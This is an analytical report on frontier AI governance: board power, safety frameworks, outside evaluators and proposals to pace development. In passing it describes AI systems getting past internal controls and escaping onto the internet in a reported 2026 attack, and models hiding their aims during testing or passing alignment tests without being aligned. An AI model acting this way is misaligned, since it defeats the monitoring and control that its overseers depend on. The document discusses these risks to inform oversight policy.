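OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 is still the best evidence of how these powers work under pressure. The board was very strong on paper. A nonprofit controlled the company, its directors owed investors nothing, and OpenAI had warned investors to think of their money almost as a donation. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave no examples.

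Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered jobs to Altman and to any colleagues who wanted to follow him. By Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, who had voted to remove Altman three days earlier. Many employees also had money at stake, since they had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. On Tuesday night OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return.

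Nobody overruled OpenAI's board, but it gave way because its staff were about to leave and carry on the same work at Microsoft. A board can stop a project for good only if the staff and computers the project depends on don't move elsewhere.

Employees might react differently if directors stopped a project over safety. The directors who fired Altman refused to explain why, so employees had little to weigh against their loyalty to him and the value of their shares. Published evidence that a model was dangerous would give employees a reason to stay, and might make it embarrassing for a rival to hire those who left. But evidence about future models is usually open to dispute, and people who stood to lose a fortune would probably dispute it.

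### Warnings that did not reach a decision

In September 2026 the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face attack, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time (Straits Times version, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, 2026). The employees said the company added no further security measures (quoted in Marcus, *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, 2026).

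The two employees remained anonymous, but the reporters had seen the emails, which are stronger evidence than recollection alone. According to a Chinese summary of the report, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), other staff said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its head of information security made most daily security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company took every safety report seriously and had dedicated channels for raising concerns. He added that it had slowed some of its AI development and knew it had to improve faster.

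Marcus wrote that the board should be liable if it did nothing about management. Under Caremark, its liability would depend on what the directors knew. If the emails never reached them, a shareholder would have to show that they had made no real effort to ensure that such warnings did. The executives who received the emails would be easier to hold liable, because they had been warned and went ahead to meet a deadline. Holding directors or executives liable would not require OpenAI to adopt better monitoring. California's suit over the attack is more likely to do that.

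A few days after the report, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and wrote in The Atlantic that its "culture is broken". Robinson says he led the writing of the safety reports for the company's major launches. He argued that OpenAI releases products, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. He said this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are getting bigger as the systems become more capable. OpenAI answered that it continues to improve its safety measures, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

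Robinson's objection applies to more than one company's conduct. Trial and error has made aircraft and medicines much safer because people survived the errors and could learn from them, but it cannot work for a failure that nobody survives.

### The pull of money

The warning of catastrophic risk in Anthropic's prospectus mainly protects the company from its investors. Someone who bought shares after reading it will find it hard to claim later that Anthropic hid the danger. The warning does nothing for people who bought no shares. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, thought it played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On his reading, the prospectus also tells investors that the business will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, so they have funded a plan that includes one of the steps safety researchers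 fear most.

Public shareholders cannot force Anthropic to carry out that plan, because the founders and the trust can outvote them on everything important. A falling share price still puts pressure on the company, because it cuts the value of employees' pay and makes raising money more expensive. Each founder owns about 240 million shares, roughly 1.4% of the company, which were worth about $14 billion at the May valuation. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their holdings, which would still leave each with nearly $3 billion.

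Sharma proposes that before a board approves a launch, it should ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay. Anthropic could easily afford one. It took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 at an adjusted operating margin of 11%, so it spent about $15 billion. Even with no revenue for three months, it would use about a ninth of its $131 billion in cash. Its commitments to buy computing power would make a stop of several years far harder. Going public has not prevented short delays. Anthropic announced the six-week delay to its next training run eleven days after its shares began trading.

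Basu reports that Altman has said OpenAI will put off its own listing until it can "make confident safety decisions". This amounts to admitting that public investors might make those decisions harder. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at the same time from private investors, who also expect a return. Staying private also lets a company disclose less. Aprill says it is hard to know how well companies like OpenAI are governed because they don't have to publish much. Delaying the listing may therefore relieve some of the pressure on OpenAI's leaders while making it harder for outsiders to see how they respond to the pressure that remains.

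### What staff can do

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people in a failing institution can leave ("exit") or speak up ("voice"), and Umoh applies this to AI researchers. Both work better when many people act together. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. The petition led Google to let its contract lapse, but the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, including Palantir.

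A single employee who reports a danger needs legal protection. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to act on the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel and keep their directors informed of the reports made through it. Those updates could help show that a board knew about a danger, which is often the hardest part of a Caremark claim.

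The act leaves large gaps. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may have to rely on more general laws. It also doesn't cover disclosures to journalists. If it covered their jobs, the act might have protected the two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives for sending those emails, but not for talking to the New York Times. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has dismissed someone in such a case for carelessness or for dissent.

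Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements let it cancel the vested shares of former employees who criticised it. It dropped those terms after journalists revealed them. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, federal law protects its employees if they report that the company has misled investors, which could include misleading them about safety.

### A chief executive who wants to stop

Suppose the head of a frontier developer came to believe that nobody could ever control a superintelligence. Acting alone, they could cancel the next training run, end internal use of the strongest models, refuse to sign new contracts for computing power and publish their reasons. No court is likely to order a company to train a model. But under Delaware law, they would need approval from the board and a majority of the voting shares to dissolve the company or sell most of its assets. If they deleted the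 weights of a profitable model without asking, they could expect to lose their job and be sued.

A leader who stopped a project might well lose their job, depending on who controls the company. OpenAI's board could replace Altman the same day. At Anthropic, the trust's directors could dismiss Amodei or protect him, and the founders' votes could keep him on the board even if he lost his job. Nobody could replace Zuckerberg or Musk. That degree of control would protect a founder who wanted to stop a project, but it also makes a reckless founder very hard to stop.

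Many of the staff would leave. California does not enforce noncompete agreements, so researchers who thought their chief executive was wrong could join a rival within days or start one. Such a split led to the founding of Anthropic, another frontier developer, as Amodei recalled at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*.

Cloud companies would also rent the freed computing power to someone else, and Google, which supplies Anthropic, could use it for its own models. If the company ran out of money, its creditors would want to sell anything valuable, including the model weights. To keep others from getting the weights, a chief executive would have to persuade the board to destroy them or lock them away while the company could still pay its debts.

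A sudden announcement would therefore probably delay the work by months and move much of it elsewhere. A chief executive would do better to win over the directors and leading researchers first, and give governments the evidence before the staff left. Amodei says that "we would stop" if AI could not be built safely. He can stop work initially by cancelling a training run, but to prevent Anthropic from resuming it, he would need the trust's directors and most of his co-founders to agree with him.

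## Company promises to stop when a model is too dangerous

If a chief executive waits until a dangerous model exists to argue for stopping, they have to persuade people who have already paid for it. Frontier developers have therefore tried to settle the question in advance by publishing safety frameworks. These consist largely of conditional promises to apply a particular safeguard or stop if a model shows a particular capability. For instance, a company might promise to withhold any model that can guide a science graduate through making a biological weapon until the company has filters that reliably block such help.

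People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on a conditional promise. Someone who doubts that models will ever help anyone make a weapon gives up nothing by promising safeguards in case they do. But this also makes the promise easy to make, and its value depends on what the company does once the condition is met. Four tests help predict that. The trigger should be clear enough for outsiders to tell when a model has reached it. Whoever decides whether a model has reached it should not stand to gain from the answer. Outsiders should be able to check the facts. Finally, the company should face consequences if it breaks the promise.

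### How the promise to stop weakened

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as saying that these levels implicitly required it "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. The promise did not depend on what rivals did, except in an extreme emergency.

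At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, made a similar promise. Each agreed to publish thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below them. The text contains no exception for competition, but each company chooses its own thresholds.

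The safeguard part of these promises has worked at least once. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help novices make biological weapons, so it released the model with the stronger protections its policy required. But eight days earlier it had amended the policy so that its security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, reasoning that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk. Anthropic had also admitted in 2024 that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. A company using such tests can fail to notice that a model has crossed a threshold, though Anthropic thought it unlikely that its own tests had missed much.

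Companies then added exceptions for competition. In October 2024 Anthropic allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. OpenAI added a similar clause to its framework in April 2025. It may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the change to its requirements, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

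These conditions are sensible, but the reasoning behind the exception is dangerous when several companies use it. Each can truthfully say that it adds little to the risk from all the others, just as each of Glover's bandits took only one bean from each plate. A company that relaxes its safeguards for this reason also gives the next company a reason to relax its own.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the general promise to pause. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen". According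 to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast", and argued that some of the old requirements had distorted its safety work. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought the company now relied on arguments that it found reasonable itself, but he gave it credit for abandoning the commitment openly instead of quietly breaking it later.

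Anthropic made this promise to the public and then released itself from it. Doing so openly was better than doing so secretly, but ordinarily only the person who receives a promise can release the person who made it. Anthropic's best defence is that it had always called the policy a living document, so careful readers knew it could change. That is fair, but it also means the promise never constrained the company much.

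### When Anthropic still promises to wait

Anthropic still promises to stop in two situations, described in an appendix to its current policy. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the company's threshold for automating AI research.

In one, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. It will then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the other, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make the same argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

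Anthropic promises to wait only if no competitor is close behind it or if every company at the frontier is careful. Its leaders describe a close race with some careless rivals, and the promise doesn't cover that situation, because one reckless competitor is enough to release the company from it. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but this only describes a choice it could make without any policy.

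These limits are also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise in Seoul not to build a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds, whatever anyone else did. Anthropic could reconcile the two by setting thresholds that take rivals' risks into account, which the Seoul text probably allows, but anyone who understood that text as a promise to stop even if rivals continued would feel cheated.

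OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. The charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger for the promise might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Keeping the promise would remove one company from the race and give the careful project more people and computing power, and so more room to slow down.

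OpenAI has not done this for anyone and still competes with Anthropic for customers, staff and computing power. It has never needed to break the promise openly, because it alone judges whether a rival is ahead, close to success and safety-minded. A company that distrusts its rivals will never find one that qualifies, so the clause has no practical effect.

### One threshold from start to finish

Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had reached its threshold for automated research, which makes this threshold the best current example of a conditional promise in operation. The threshold matters because AI that greatly speeds up AI research could quickly bring on every other danger. Anthropic reaches it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also reaches it if three conditions hold: it observes or expects a doubling in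 the rate at which AI capabilities improve, automation plausibly explains much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings 3 times as much computing power and algorithms that are 3 times as efficient, which is like training with 9 times as much computing power (3 × 3). Doubling that rate would mean an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in one year.

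Every three to six months, Anthropic's own experts write a report on the risks of its models. In August 2026 they found that AI progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, which is the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR read the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. That is 1.5% below the threshold, and nobody can measure AI progress that precisely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

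Anthropic reworded its definition of the threshold in April and again on 8 July, a week before the date that the August report covers. The July wording makes clear that the threshold is not met if AI's help only offsets a slowdown from other causes. The rewording may well be an honest attempt to define something difficult, but a threshold binds a company only loosely if the company can rewrite it shortly before measuring itself against it.

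The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the decision. They usually inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards, but if the case rests largely on the risks rivals pose, both bodies have to approve it. At least 200 employees see the full report and can object.

Anthropic made the November announcement in documents for investors, and Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it might soon meet its threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had written that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold,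 "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because the earlier one was about a single model.

The policy sensibly counts expected progress. Benchmarks show how fast research was going some time ago, so a company that waited for them would act late. But outsiders cannot check Anthropic's forecast, because the company did not disclose which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

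Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. At this stage, it plans to run ambitious security research, log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems, examine its models' alignment systematically, and search harder for ways its safeguards could be bypassed. It must also get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a highly capable model. Anthropic based its determination on future models, so it is unclear whether any current model counts as highly capable.

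The recommendations for the whole industry set a much stricter standard, which Anthropic does not promise to meet. Under it, a developer at this stage should be able to argue convincingly that neither state-backed thieves nor its own chief executive could use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models have not acquired dangerous goals.

Anthropic was still considering what else should follow. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) reports that the company told investors on 2 November that it had no plans to let Claude design and build later frontier models without substantial human oversight, even if that became technically possible, and that it might change its policy to preserve human control. When the company delayed its next training run at the end of the month, Amodei presented the delay as a voluntary step towards the laws he wants, not as something the threshold required.

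### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the industry made a new joint promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control and auditing:

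1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

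The accord creates no legal requirements. President Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks treated the matter as largely settled, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start". The text allows both readings because it mentions that laws might eventually make sense but sets no date or condition for them.

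Much of the accord describes what the companies already did. In *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, Deutscher (2026) notes that leading developers had internal controls before they signed, and that OpenAI's model got past one of them before attacking Hugging Face. The outside auditors and board committees could still be an improvement at companies that lack them. But none of the four layers specifies a danger at which a company must stop, so on that point the accord is weaker than the promise most of the same companies made in Seoul.

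| Promise | Clear trigger? | Independent decider? | Outside checking? | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | Only a suggested one | No | No | Reputation |
| Anthropic's first policy (2023) | Fairly clear | No | Very little | Reputation |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Each company sets its own | No | Left to each company | Reputation |
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | Fairly clear, with an exception for careless rivals | Partly, since the safety committee can halt releases | At OpenAI's invitation | Mainly reputation |
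| Anthropic's policy (2026) | Detailed but hard to measure | Partly, if the case rests on rivals' risks | Yes, with redactions | Mainly reputation |
| White House accord (2026) | None for stopping | A board committee oversees | Yes, by an auditor the company appoints | Reputation |

Outside checking has improved the most since 2018, while the consequences of breaking a promise have hardly changed. Anthropic abandoned its best-known safety commitment in February 2026, and investors valued it at $965 billion in May, so the damage to its reputation cannot have cost it much. California can now fine a large developer that violates the framework state law requires it to publish, but Anthropic keeps its compliance documents separate from this policy.

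### What outside checking has found

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work or undermine human control. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples omitted from the report's public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

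This is reassuring about the summer of 2026 but worrying about later years, because a limit on what models can do protects people only until newer models overcome it, and Anthropic expects its progress to accelerate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also judges it "very unlikely" that the company's models have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, but only "somewhat likely" that its precautions would prevent a catastrophe if they did.

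METR has had more access to Anthropic since October, with six of its employees working in the company's offices using company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two further evaluators, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. The company wants evaluators to know as much about its systems as it does.

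Such access also lets evaluators look at models before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator inside the company can also examine its monitoring and how staff respond to alarms, which a test of the model alone would miss.

The first large result of the new arrangement was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably explained most of the speed-up. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate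 other developers. That concern is legitimate, and perhaps even a safety reason, but it means the public now has to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to restrain Anthropic. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw.

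Anthropic's policy partly answers this point by barring outside reviewers who have a financial stake in the company or who are relatives, partners or housemates of its staff. METR's published criticism is also better evidence of its independence than any rule. But Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. It can tell the public that a project is too dangerous, and Anthropic can still carry on or end METR's access.

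OpenAI has been slower to give outside assessors access. Altman pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the arrangement fell short of the pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, a weaker commitment than Altman's pledge.

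Perfect access would not solve the scientific problem of how to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because nobody has settled the methods for doing this. When a model scores well on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether it is well-behaved or has only learned to pass them. AI evaluators also have to work out their standards during the audit, without the kind of agreed standards that accountants use to check a company's books.

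### What would make Anthropic stop

Amodei promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This promise is broader than anything in the company's policy because he attached no condition about competitors. It does badly on all four tests. The trigger is a change of belief, the people who would have to change their beliefs run the company, outsiders cannot observe those beliefs, and breaking the promise would carry no penalty.

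The condition for stopping is also almost impossible to meet. No one has proved that a superintelligence cannot be controlled, and a researcher could fail to align AI for twenty years and still sincerely believe that somebody will manage it one day. The promise would be much more useful if Amodei meant only that Anthropic would stop once it no longer expected to succeed with the methods and time available. Evan Hubinger's admission that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence would then be a reason not to build superintelligence until there was such a plan.

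Some evidence should count heavily toward stopping even if it doesn't prove that a model is too dangerous. Researchers might find that a model had hidden its aims during testing, and that retraining only taught it to hide them better. Alignment methods might keep failing in new situations as models became more capable. Or outside reviewers might no longer be able to call the risk low without assuming that the models were too weak to do much harm.

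The last of these would be the best trigger, because METR already separates the models' limited capabilities from the company's safeguards when it explains its verdict. Anthropic could promise not to train a more capable model once limited capabilities no longer kept the risk low, unless reviewers with full access agreed that its safeguards and alignment training were enough. This would also put the burden of proof on the developer, whereas Amodei now promises to stop only if he becomes convinced that safety is impossible.

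Amodei should not judge whether the safeguards are enough. He has a fortune in Anthropic's shares and has spent years arguing that the company makes the world safer, so he would find it harder than most people to conclude that it should stop. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is better placed to judge. Its members have no financial stake in the company, they approve the outside reviewers, and since April they have been able to demand a review of any risk report. They could ask METR whether Anthropic's case for safety would still hold for a more capable model. If METR said no, the directors they elect could order a halt, though the trustees themselves could not.

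## Slowing development without stopping it

Pacing means slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up. In July 2026, employees of frontier developers asked for the means to do this, and Amodei adopted the idea on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, endorsed his call the same day.

Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would host embedded evaluators, democratic governments would work with industry to govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek China's cooperation on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Anthropic took the first step on its own. The other two depend on governments, so the endorsements committed the chief executives to very little. They were still useful, because a company loses much less by slowing down if its rivals do too, and each company now knew that the others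 had said they wanted to slow down.

Developers could slow down by delaying a training run, waiting before they use a new model in research, limiting the computing power for research, or agreeing not to build models above a certain capability level.

### Delaying a training run

Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, although no security incident had prompted the move. Amodei said the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026) reports that, besides working on security and alignment, Anthropic planned to replace some of what it gets from outside suppliers. It moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards,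 while smaller-scale research and development continued.

Moving staff from capabilities to safety may matter more than the six-week delay. During the delay, Anthropic's researchers can keep looking for better ways to train models, so the model they start in January may be more capable than the one they would have started in November. Moving staff slows capabilities work and speeds up safety work.

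Anthropic is also holding back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This protects the public from misuse and costs Anthropic sales, but it does little to slow research, because the company's own staff can still use the unreleased models.

By contrast, OpenAI delayed training in September after an agent escaped onto the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). A company can more easily justify a delay to its investors after something has gone wrong. Anthropic's delay is probably the better precedent, because the first serious failure of a much more capable model might be irreversible.

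### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, AI models make the arithmetic on a company's chips more efficient or write code that filters training data, which they have done for years. At the other end, a model would build its successor, which would build another, without any human intervention or understanding. He thinks it would be dangerous for any company to go that far, and he wants a legal limit somewhere in between.

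He proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a significantly more capable model, during which the company could not use that model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic is experimenting with its own 14-day version for each model that "advances the frontier".

The wait gives people time to examine a model before it influences its successor. If a model with hidden aims writes training data or edits training code on its first day, removing the model later may not undo the damage. Two weeks is a short time to find such aims, but it is better than none.

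Enforcing the wait would be difficult. Because Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, the company has to keep each new model out of a lot of everyday work. Amodei's wording lets staff use the model for safety research, but a tool that speeds up safety experiments usually speeds up other experiments too. A company could also avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps, none of them "significant".

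### Capping computing power for research

AI research uses computing power for experiments and for the AI models that increasingly design them. A research compute cap limits the total computing power a company may use for both, but doesn't limit what it uses to serve customers.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published Lifland's response to Amodei, prefers these caps to another of Amodei's proposals, to block models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Someone would have to judge whether each model's safeguards are good enough, and Lifland expects such judgements to be contested because the science of risk assessment is so undeveloped. A cap requires much less judgement, since an inspector can count chips and check what they are doing.

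The main weakness of a cap is that researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. A commenter at METR, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, said that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from such efficiency gains. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, algorithms become 3 times as efficient. At that rate, a cap that halved a company's research computing power would lose its effect in about seven and a half months (3^0.63 ≈ 2). The cap should also slow the discovery of better algorithms, so its effect would last somewhat longer, but regulators would have to keep tightening it.

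They would also need to know how companies use their chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how the company allocates computing power, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its agents. The company plans to have embedded evaluators monitor these figures. A cap would require similar checks at every company, because the same chips can serve customers in the afternoon and run experiments overnight.

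### Limits on capability

Several speakers at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley in October, said that developers may need to limit how intelligent their systems become. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, found this the most striking idea he heard there, but noted that the speakers gave few details and that nobody yet had the means to enforce such a limit.

A limit on AI development requires a measure, and on 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist suggested one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The paper argued that most of what modern AI can do comes from learning to predict text. A model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and perplexity measures how uncertain it is about the next token. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as though it were choosing between two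 equally likely tokens. At a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4. Researchers usually use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss. A perplexity of 2 is a loss of about 0.69, and a lower loss means better prediction.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" to appear when loss falls to about 0.68–0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects models at that level to be harder to audit and more aware that they are being tested. He therefore proposed that developers agree on a limit and not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone was a successor to current monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

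There may be little time to reach any agreement. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI would have taken eleven months to get from 0.70 to 0.68 at the old rate, compared with about seven weeks at the new one.

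Altman and Brockman endorsed the idea on 30 November, calling perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin reports that they would let the limits rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improve, and would require a developer to show that it has enough safeguards before it passes each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

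Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures, but he had three objections to using loss as a limit.

First, loss doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. In Kaplan's figures, which 杨 cites, two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

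Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by adjusting their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. A limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also raised the problem that companies waiting at the limit could spend the time finding better ways to train.

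Perplexity is also hard to compare across companies because their models divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of one quarter, while another splits the word in two and gives each half a probability of one half. Both give the whole word the same probability, but the first model has a perplexity of 4 and the second has a perplexity of 2. Measuring uncertainty per character would solve this. Companies would also need a common set of test texts that none of them had used in training. OpenAI took its test text from its own code.

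Kaplan's objections are convincing against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki did not propose one. He wrote of "perplexity and other measurements", and Kaplan would add the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Loss is still worth including because developers can measure it before they have a finished product they want to use. Cheating is the hardest problem. Companies now try to make their loss as low as they can, but under a limit they would have a reason to make it look high, and only someone with access to their training methods could detect this.

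### How much time these steps would buy

Lifland and his colleagues estimated how far some of these measures would push back dangerous AI:

| Measure | What it postpones | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| A 14-day wait, kept up throughout | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks |
| The same | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
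| A wait of 60 to 90 days | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months |
| The same | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay slows development less than the 14-day wait because it happens once and holds up only pretraining while other research goes on. The 14-day wait applies repeatedly, including in the later period when each new model would speed up research the most.

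Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose the next model would make research 5% faster but arrives six weeks late. Researchers then spend 42 days on work that would have taken 40 with it, so they lose two days. If a later model would double the speed of research, they would lose seven days to a delay of only 14, and 14 days if two such models were each delayed that long.

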